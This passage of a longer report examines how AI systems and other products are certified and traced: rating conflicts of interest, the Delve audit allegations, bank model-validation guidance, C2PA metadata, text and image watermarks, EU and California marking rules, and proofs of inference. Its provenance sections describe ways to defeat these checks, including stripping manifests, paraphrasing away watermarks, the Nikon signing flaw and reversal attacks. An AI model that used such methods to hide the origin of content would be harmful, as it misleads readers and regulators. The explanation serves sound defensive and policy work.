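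Suppose a certifier has 100 clients who each pay $20,000 a year, and it finds that ten of them don't meet the standard. If it fails them and they all move to a more lenient competitor, it loses $200,000 a year. If it passes them, each has, say, a 2% chance per year of a failure that someone traces to the bad audit, which would cost the certifier $500,000 in lost business. The expected cost of passing them is 10 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $100,000 a year, half of what it would lose by failing them. If a regulator retested a fifth of all clients each year and caught every false pass among them, that expected cost would rise to at least $1 million.

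Grades can be inflated even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an honest auditor passes an unfit product by mistake 10% of the time. A vendor that tries three auditors and shows buyers only the best result has a 27% chance of a pass, provided the auditors' mistakes are independent. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. The bias grows as products become harder to judge, because honest raters then disagree more and the vendor has more to gain from picking among them. AI systems are hard to judge, so their ratings are likely to have this bias.

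### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with triple-A as the best grade. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the issuers, the borrowers issuing the debt. In the years before 2008, banks bundled many home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank that disliked one agency's view could take its business to another.

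The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to find the causes of the financial crisis, states that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A from 2000 to 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States had that grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and it cut 73% to "junk", the grades for speculative investments. Its revenue from rating these and similar complex securities grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

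These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but they don't show that the fees were to blame. Moody's models gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, and many people with no fees at stake made the same mistake.

Better evidence about the fees comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a few years they rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during those years. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker, which is where a conflict of interest should matter most.

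In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations from the boom. Banks often built these securities out of other mortgage securities. A leading rating agency had frequently adjusted the triple-A portion above what its own main model supported. The securities with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, so the adjustments can't mostly have reflected good judgement that the model lacked.

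### Publishing the raters' record

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now requires registered agencies to publish their rating histories and report, in a standard format, how often the ratings in each grade changed or ended in default over one, three and ten years. Anyone can compare the grades with what happened to the borrowers, much as the hospital checked the calibration of its confidence scores. However, agencies can wait twelve months before adding issuer-paid ratings to the histories.

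The evidence that the reforms improved ratings is poor. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the main reform law of 2010. After the law, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The law increased both the agencies' legal liability and their duty to disclose, and the study can't separate their effects. It is therefore weak evidence against publishing track records, though it counts against the idea that threatening raters makes them more accurate.

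Baghai and Becker (2020) describe a more worrying case in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*. A procedural mistake by S&P in 2011 shut it out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities. It then eased its standards relative to other agencies, and issuers began to hire it again. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay more than $77 million to settle charges by the SEC and two states over its ratings of such securities, and to stop rating one type of them for a year.

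A published record puts pressure on a rater only if the people who hire raters want accuracy. Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers hire the raters. The 2010 law also required the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign raters to certain securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 but didn't adopt the system.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did take the choice of auditor away from the audited. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its auditors.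 For the other, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

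Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to act on a true report. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

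This is the strongest evidence that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can correct the problem, because plants were assigned to the new rules at random. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether assigning auditors at random would work without the back-checks. Smoke is also easier to audit than software, because a second team can repeat a reading at the same chimney, while a vendor may have replaced its model before anyone can check it again. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for the whole state in 2015.

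### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling sham audits. Delve's software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments, which outside auditors are supposed to carry out independently.

DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the start-up Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms merely signed them. The post also describes ready-made minutes, which clients could adopt with a click, for board meetings that never took place. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients over a six-month period used one of two audit firms, and Delve told clients that no client had ever failed an audit.

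The main evidence in the Delve case is a once-public spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* summarizes DeepDelver's analysis of them. According to that analysis, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were near-identical, and the test results and conclusions were complete before clients supplied any evidence. Captain Compliance advertises a competing service, so its account is not independent support for the figures.

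Delve denies the allegations. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that clients may choose their own auditor, and that standard templates are normal in the industry. In a later statement, Delve said that it neither fakes evidence nor signs audit reports. It also accused the anonymous author of using "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context.

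Delve has a point about templates. Two companies that use the same cloud provider and controls could honestly get reports with similar wording, so similarity alone is weak evidence of fraud. The alleged timing is much stronger evidence, because nobody can know the result of a test before doing it. Even then, an auditor might have replaced the draft text after real testing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would help settle the matter.

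The allegations against Delve remain unproven. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and that one of the founders described this as "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links Delve to a data breach at another company, Mercor. The legal action it describes is an investigation of that breach by plaintiffs' law firms, not a finding against Delve.

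If the allegations are true, the clients were partly responsible. DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000. A company that needs a report to close a sale has little reason to pay more for a stricter audit. Its customers might want one, but Corporate Compliance Insights observes that they tend to relax and move on once they have the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it.

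American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports normally undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm inspects a sample of their work. But a firm usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the review has a conflict of interest like that of the original audit. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight has not kept pace with the market and that the AICPA, the professional body behind SOC 2, needs to police the use of its logo.

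### Banks and the models they buy

Bank regulators have taken a different approach, which is to make the buyer do the checking. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or which payments look fraudulent, and they buy many of these from vendors. US regulators have expected banks to validate such models since at least 2011. The guidance now in force dates from 17 April 2026. The three federal bank regulators issued it jointly, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the older documents it replaced. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

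Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank validates a model by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. If the bank bought the model, it can do this itself or hire someone else. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code or data, but the bank can still compare outputs with outcomes. For example, if a credit model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers will default, and 180 default instead of about 100, the bank has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

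The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The hospital's rheumatologists, for example, might have the expertise and independence to find that the system misses urgent letters, but not the standing to get it turned off.

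This guidance is not binding. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI (including language models) and AI agents because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore cover a conventional model that a bank bought to score loan applications, but not a language model it bought to sort customers' letters. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

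American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers on their own to work out the risks of AI agents. In April, the regulators promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

Bank examiners have since received some guidance on inspecting AI. In September a group representing state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for these inspections, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Following an executive order, the framework uses "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial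 intelligence, so the term doesn't limit it to exceptionally capable systems.

OCC (2026) suggests that banks may classify a system by what could happen if it fails and how much it can do without a person, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a referral system that closes cases should get stricter checks than one that only suggests a label, even if both use the same model.

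The OCC's framework lists testing, vendor risk and independent challenge among the sources of assurance. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the older model principles only "may be instructive" here, and that how independent the checks are may vary with the use. The framework creates no new duties for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). US banks therefore have no specific federal standard for validating a language model they buy.

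### Which corrections AI ratings use

| Correction | Where people have tried it | Use in AI ratings and certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the rater | Gujarat | The AI Safety Index, but not certificates |
| The rated party doesn't pay the rater | Gujarat | The AI Safety Index, but not certificates |
| A second team repeats some of the work | Gujarat | Partly, through peer review and accreditation |
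| Raters publish how their grades compared with results | Credit ratings | Past grades only |
| The buyer tests the product | Banks | Left to each buyer |

The AI Safety Index avoids the conflict of interest in paid ratings because the Future of Life Institute chooses the companies and reviewers and doesn't charge the companies. But companies that aren't clients can refuse to cooperate, and four didn't respond to the Index's survey. Auditors paid by the company generally see more. METR's October review of Anthropic also depended on what the company chose to share.

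Many certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are accredited by a separate body, which watches them carry out some of their audits. The auditors know that someone is watching, unlike in a Gujarat back-check. The accreditor could come closer to a back-check by picking finished audits at random and repeating part of the testing without warning the certifier. AIUC-1's repeated tests also leave the conflict of interest in place if the vendor still chooses the tester.

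AI raters would struggle to publish a record like the credit agencies' because they have no agreed equivalent of a default. It is easy to tell whether a borrower paid on time, but people could argue for months about whether a wrong label counts as a product failure. Certifiers could start with cruder figures, such as how many of their clients later reported a serious incident and how many applicants they turned down.

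A buyer can already ask an auditor what share of vendors it passes. If one vendor in ten deserved to fail, an honest auditor would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row. An honest auditor can still have a perfect pass rate, since vendors often fix problems before the final report and weak ones may drop out before the audit ends. A buyer who sees a perfect rate should therefore ask the auditor for examples of problems it made vendors fix.

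## Provenance records for images, video, audio and text

An editor who wants to know whether a photograph came from a camera or an AI company's image generator needs a record for that particular photograph, which even an honest audit of the company won't provide. Software can attach signed information to the file, hide a signal in the content, or store a short code in a database and compare later copies with it.

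| Method | Where the information is | After a screenshot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, beside the content | Gone | Anyone can remove it |
| Invisible watermark | In the content | Often still detectable | Detectors make errors in both directions |
| Fingerprint | In a database | Often still matches | Unrelated items can match |

### A photograph with Content Credentials

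The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main open standard for signed metadata. Suppose a river floods the hospital's entrance, and a newspaper photographer takes a picture with a camera that follows the standard. The camera's software writes several statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls these statements assertions. One of them contains a hash of the image data, which ties the record to that picture alone.

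The software then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a short document (the claim) and signs the claim with the camera's private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera stores in the image file.

Anyone can create a pair of keys, so the manifest also includes a signing certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to a particular company. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. The company is normally the maker of the camera or software, so the certificate doesn't identify the photographer. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional addition for people who want to prove their part in the work.

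When a picture editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the photograph, the image data no longer matches the hash in the camera's manifest. If the editing software follows the standard, it writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits. It keeps the camera's manifest as the history of an "ingredient" and signs the new claim with its own key.

When a reader opens the published picture in a verification tool, the tool makes a series of checks, which C2PA sets out in this order:

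1. Find the most recent manifest and its claim.
2. Check the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against the trust list.
3. Check the time-stamp, if there is one, to establish when the software signed.
4. Check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
5. Hash each assertion again and compare the results with the claim.
6. Check the manifests of any ingredients.
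7. Hash the image again and compare the result with the assertion.

If a forger adds a boat to the flood image, step 7 fails. If the forger also replaces the image hash in the assertion, step 5 fails, and if the forger rewrites the claim to match, step 2 fails. The forger could sign the new claim with a different key, but that key's certificate wouldn't lead back to the trust list. Deleting the manifest is much easier and leaves an ordinary image file with no provenance record.

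The newspaper didn't publish the uncropped original, so the reader's tool can't repeat step 7 for it. The reader therefore has to trust that the editing software listed the edits correctly.

### What a valid record proves

If every check succeeds, whoever controls the signing key approved these assertions, and nobody has changed the file since. The picture can still mislead, because the photographer could have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood, or the newspaper could print a real picture with a caption about a different hospital. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has to keep reminding lawmakers that such labels show where something came from, not whether it is true, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

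The assertions can also be false. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a way to make the camera sign a picture it should have rejected. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that a user could combine several images, including one from a camera without C2PA, into a picture that passed the authenticity checks.

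Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Later that month it announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* (2025) points out that fixing the camera's software would not have been enough, because pictures already signed through the flaw would still have passed. But revocation applies to a whole certificate rather than to individual pictures, so it can't separate the false pictures from genuine ones signed by the same camera.

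The Nikon camera signed a false record with its own key, so nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography. A verification tool could not detect that the record was false until Nikon revoked the certificates.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark can survive when the metadata is lost, because it is part of the content. In a simple scheme for images, software uses a secret key to generate a pattern with +1 or −1 for each pixel, then slightly brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels. A detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness by its number in the pattern and adds up the results. These nearly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one, millions of tiny changes add up to a high score. Newer systems use neural networks to make marks that survive more editing, but someone still has to choose the score at which the detector reports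 a watermark.

A text watermark uses the random choices a language model makes as it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's method replaces the usual random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

In a simplified version, the software uses the key and the preceding words to assign every possible next token a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. It then draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities and writes the one with a 1. If both have the same number, it picks either. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely after "The weather today was cold and". Half of the time, the two draws are different words, and the chosen word has a 75% chance of having a 1. The other half of the time, they are the same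 word, and the chance is 50%. The overall chance is therefore 62.5%. Readers don't notice, because "grey" and "overcast" still appear equally often across many texts.

Anyone with the key can recalculate the zeros and ones for a given text. If k of its n tokens have a 1, a suitable detection statistic is

z = (2k − n)/√n

In unmarked text, about half of the tokens have a 1, so z is usually close to 0. It exceeds 2.33 in about 1% of unmarked texts and 3.09 in about 0.1%. A higher threshold therefore produces fewer false alarms, but the detector also misses more of the marked texts. If 60% of the tokens in marked text have a 1, the detection rates are roughly:

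| Length of marked text | Detected with 1% false positives | Detected with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 16% | 4% |
| 200 tokens | 69% | 40% |
| 1,000 tokens | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

SynthID-Text repeats the contest several times for each token, which gives its detector more to count, but the trade-off between false positives and missed watermarks remains. Suppose a medical journal checks 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each, and 500 of them have a watermark. At a 1% false-positive rate, the simplified detector flags about 345 marked texts and 95 unmarked ones, so more than a fifth of the texts it flags were written without the model. At 0.1%, it flags about ten unmarked texts but misses 300 of the marked ones. Anthropic's explanation doesn't give a false-positive rate for its detector, so outsiders can't make this calculation for Claude.

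### Why text is harder to mark

Text copied from a chat window has nowhere to store signed metadata, so a watermark is usually the only mark it can have. A watermark works only where the model could have chosen different words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry the signal. Anthropic says factual passages and computer code therefore contain less of the watermark than other writing. The hospital's label "routine" is a single word, so no watermark could show which system wrote it.

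Short texts are a problem for the same reason. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, says watermarking harms quality only in texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many referral letters are not much longer than that.

Editing weakens the mark too. Anthropic expects it to survive light changes but not a complete rewrite. Someone who wants to hide that they used Claude could ask another company's model to paraphrase the text. Anthropic can't use its key to detect any watermark that model adds.

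Even a correct detection doesn't show that Claude wrote the original text, because Anthropic says the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If a GP writes a referral letter in Polish and Claude translates it, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even though all the medical facts came from the GP. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude merely to tidy up a release could give it an AI signature. For plain text, this is unlikely if Claude corrects only a few commas, because too few of the words are Claude's. The risk is greater for supported file types, because Claude attaches signed C2PA metadata to files it has processed as well as files it has created.

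By December 2026, most of the Claude models Anthropic listed supported text watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. The text detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. A GP or a patient can check a file's metadata for free, but can't normally check a letter's wording for a watermark.

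### Fingerprints

A fingerprint, or soft hash, is a code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. SHA-256 doesn't work for this because changing one pixel produces a completely different code. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, eight rows of nine, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, giving 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or brightening the picture changes few of them, so a tool can treat two pictures as copies if, say, no more than ten digits differ.

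The tolerance also allows false matches. If the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would match by this rule about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through a database of a billion pictures would return about ten false matches. Real pictures would probably produce more, because many share a layout, with a bright sky above a dark ground.

Fingerprints don't alter the content, and nobody can strip them from a file. But a match only shows that the database contains something similar. The search finds nothing if nobody has stored the original, and it returns a false description if somebody has stored a fake with one.

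### Microsoft's study of combined methods

A file can have all three kinds of record, and one may survive when another fails. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, examined how well the records work together. According to The Decoder, the researchers modelled 60 combinations under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave what they call high-confidence authentication. The other 40 gave weaker results or none.

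High confidence required either a valid C2PA manifest in the file that matched the content, or a watermark that pointed to such a manifest in outside storage. The watermark helps when someone takes a screenshot, which doesn't contain the manifest, because a tool can read an identifier from the watermark and retrieve the stored copy. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the figure of 20 in 60 is not a success rate for real pictures.

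Fingerprints did not produce high-confidence results in the study. Microsoft's summary, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, says fingerprints can help human investigators but may be expensive to run at scale. The researchers recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, because weaker ones could confuse people. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in a finding that favours C2PA manifests. The finding is still plausible, because a fingerprint match contains no signature from a known company.

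The researchers also describe reversal attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. To discredit a real photograph of the flood, an attacker could use an AI tool to change one small patch of it. The tool would correctly sign the picture as modified with AI. Every signature would be valid, but a careless platform might then label the picture "AI-generated". The researchers propose that platforms show which part of the picture changed, along with a preview of the original.

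In the opposite attack, someone generates a picture of a flood that never happened, removes its watermark and manifest, and adds a forged camera manifest. A verification tool that checks signatures but has no reliable list of trusted signers would report the picture as authentic. The trust list prevents this version, but it wouldn't have helped with the Nikon flaw, because the signer was genuine.

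According to the study, signing is most secure in a protected cloud service. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can change the software or misuse the keys. Microsoft's summary states that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results. Microsoft recommends secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor that protect the signing process. An enclave would make a key harder to steal, but it might not stop a camera from signing the wrong picture, as a Nikon camera did.

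Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at UC Berkeley who did not take part in the study, told MIT Technology Review that wide use of Microsoft's approach would make deceiving the public much harder, but that skilled attackers could still get around it. The Decoder reports that Microsoft made no binding commitment to adopt the recommendations across its products.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

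An image without a provenance record may come from one of the many cameras that don't sign pictures, or from an AI tool that doesn't mark its output. It may also have lost its record when someone took a screenshot or converted the file. People who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark.

Even when AI companies have promised to mark their output, viewers often don't see a label. In an October 2025 test, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

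In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from tools by Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The results depended on the tool, the platform and the device Indicator uploaded from. Meta's tool didn't seem to add C2PA metadata, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Some platforms also read the metadata without showing it to users, as a senior Adobe manager who works on the standard told Indicator after the first audit.

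At these rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half of the pictures in someone's feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 14% of those and none of the real ones. A picture without a label still has a 46% chance of being AI-generated. If the platform labels 67%, the chance is 25%. These assumptions are favourable because all the tools in Indicator's test came from large companies that had publicly supported labelling.

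A viewer could instead check the picture with the AI company's own detector, if there is one. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for these detectors at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified all the test images from the company's own AI tool.

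General detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation, so they don't need a mark. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's team put the accuracy of proprietary detectors at about 95% when nobody is trying to fool them, and that of free ones below 70%. If 20 of 1,000 pictures are fake and a detector is right about 95% of both the real and the fake ones, it will flag 19 fakes and 49 real pictures. Targeted attacks have pushed some detectors' accuracy below 30%.

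### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, providers had until 2 December to add marks to systems already on the market. AI tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material are exempt. It is unclear where that exemption ends, for example when software sharpens a photograph by inventing plausible detail.

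Organisations that use AI to publish deepfakes must tell the public. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written report on the flood without a visible label if an editor had checked it and taken responsibility for it.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these duties on 10 June 2026. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that most content needs both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method is good enough. Plain text needs only one mark. Fingerprints are optional and can't replace the required marks. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free, although they may restrict text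 detectors to verified experts.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for organisations that use AI, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign must show regulators that its own methods are adequate.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office enforces the marking rules for systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model, and for systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other cases. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (early August 2026) describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers but mentions no fines or investigations. The grace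 period for older systems ended only days before this was written, so regulators have had almost no time to act.

### The California AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only images, video and audio. The state rewrote much of it on 30 September through SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The act originally applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but now applies to any generative system the public can use in California. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

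Providers must still embed a hidden disclosure, as far as technically feasible. It must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) requires this disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Microsoft's researchers warn that current methods can't fully meet such requirements, since skilled attackers can remove even invisible watermarks.

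Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their disclosures. They can now meet this requirement by directing users to a suitable tool from another company, which may help some of the seven companies that had no detector in August.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single fault that lasts a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest AI companies. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but members of the public can't. SB 1000 also bars any lawsuit filed before it took effect if the conduct would be legal under the new rules.

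From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data and show it to users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Many of the labels in Indicator's audits disappeared at this step. By 2 February 2027, signatories of the EU code must have a way for detection tools to work with different companies' watermarks. California's rules for makers of cameras and recorders start in 2028.

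## Tracing an output to its model, data and sources

After the error with the 71-year-old woman's letter, the hospital wants to know which version of the model wrote the label, what data shaped that version, and which documents the software gave the model. A one-word label such as "routine" is too short to carry a watermark, so the hospital has to trace it through records kept outside the text. A vendor can record the version and the documents exactly if it chooses to, but nobody can yet say exactly how the training data led to one label.

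### Signed weights and bills of materials

A developer stores a model's weights, the numbers set during training, in files. It can hash and sign these files much as a C2PA camera signs a photograph. Before loading the model, the vendor's server computes the hash again and checks the signature. This would detect the change if an attacker had altered some of the weights so that the model marked certain letters as routine.

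The server makes this check when it loads the file, so the check doesn't prove that the server used the same file for a particular letter. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the hospital can't repeat the check and has only a version name. Many services accept a general name that always refers to the newest release, so the same name can mean one set of weights in March and another in June. The hospital should therefore ask for a dated version and store its name with every label.

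An AI bill of materials lists the other parts of a product. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes it as a machine-readable inventory that covers a model's origins, licences and datasets. For the referral system, the inventory might list the base model the vendor started from, the letters used for further training and the software that extracts text from scans. If someone later finds a fault in the base model, the hospital can search its inventories for every product built on that model.

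These inventories often contain only what the developer chose to write. According to *ES-Trace* (2026), the programs that generate them commonly take entries from the model card, the developer's own description of the model. If the card omits a dataset, the inventory will probably omit it too. Large studies of the inventories' completeness rely on the generators' own measures, so a high score may mean only that the fields were filled in.

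### Attestation and proofs of inference

Hardware attestation lets a hospital check which model version a vendor's server has loaded. Some processors have a protected area that contains a private key from the chipmaker. The processor hashes the software and weights that the server loads, adds a random number that the hospital has just sent, and signs the result with this key. The hospital checks the signature against the chipmaker's public key and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested. The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old reply.

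The attested software also has to sign each label together with a hash of the letter, because the vendor could otherwise attest one server and send the letters to another. This method adds little computation, since the server runs the model only once and in the ordinary way. But the hospital has to trust the chipmaker, and someone with physical access to the machine might be able to extract the key.

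A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights, applied to that input, produce that output. If it uses a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can check this without seeing the weights. The proof covers only the calculation, so an incorrect answer of "routine" can still have a valid proof.

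Zero-knowledge proofs take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested the zkLLM system on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Making a proof for one run of the model took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites other work in which a different system took 2,646 seconds per token for the same model. With zkLLM, one run of the 13-billion-parameter version took 803 seconds to prove. A model normally needs one run for each token it writes, so at that rate a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

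The referral system is an easier case because its answer is one word. At 388 seconds per label, one machine would need about 72 days to produce proofs for the 16,000 referrals that NHS Lothian's gastroenterology service receives each year. A hospital could probably manage that for a small model that only writes labels, but not for a large one that writes reports.

The time and memory needed to generate proofs still seriously limit their use on larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that provers run out of memory before the speed of moving data becomes the limit, and that the most demanding step depends on the proof system and the length of the input, so speeding up any single step won't help in every case. Proofs about training face similar limits. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proving work for a 512-token check took 16 seconds on a model with 125 million parameters and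 131 seconds on one with 13 billion.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation, then reveals those along one path through the network for the client to check. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. However, the proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and reveals some of the weights. A single check could also miss cheating in a small part of the calculation.

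### Testing a service from outside

Without attestation or proofs, a buyer can only study the text a service returns. A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of resellers that silently downgraded or switched models, though it notes that misconfiguration can have the same effect.

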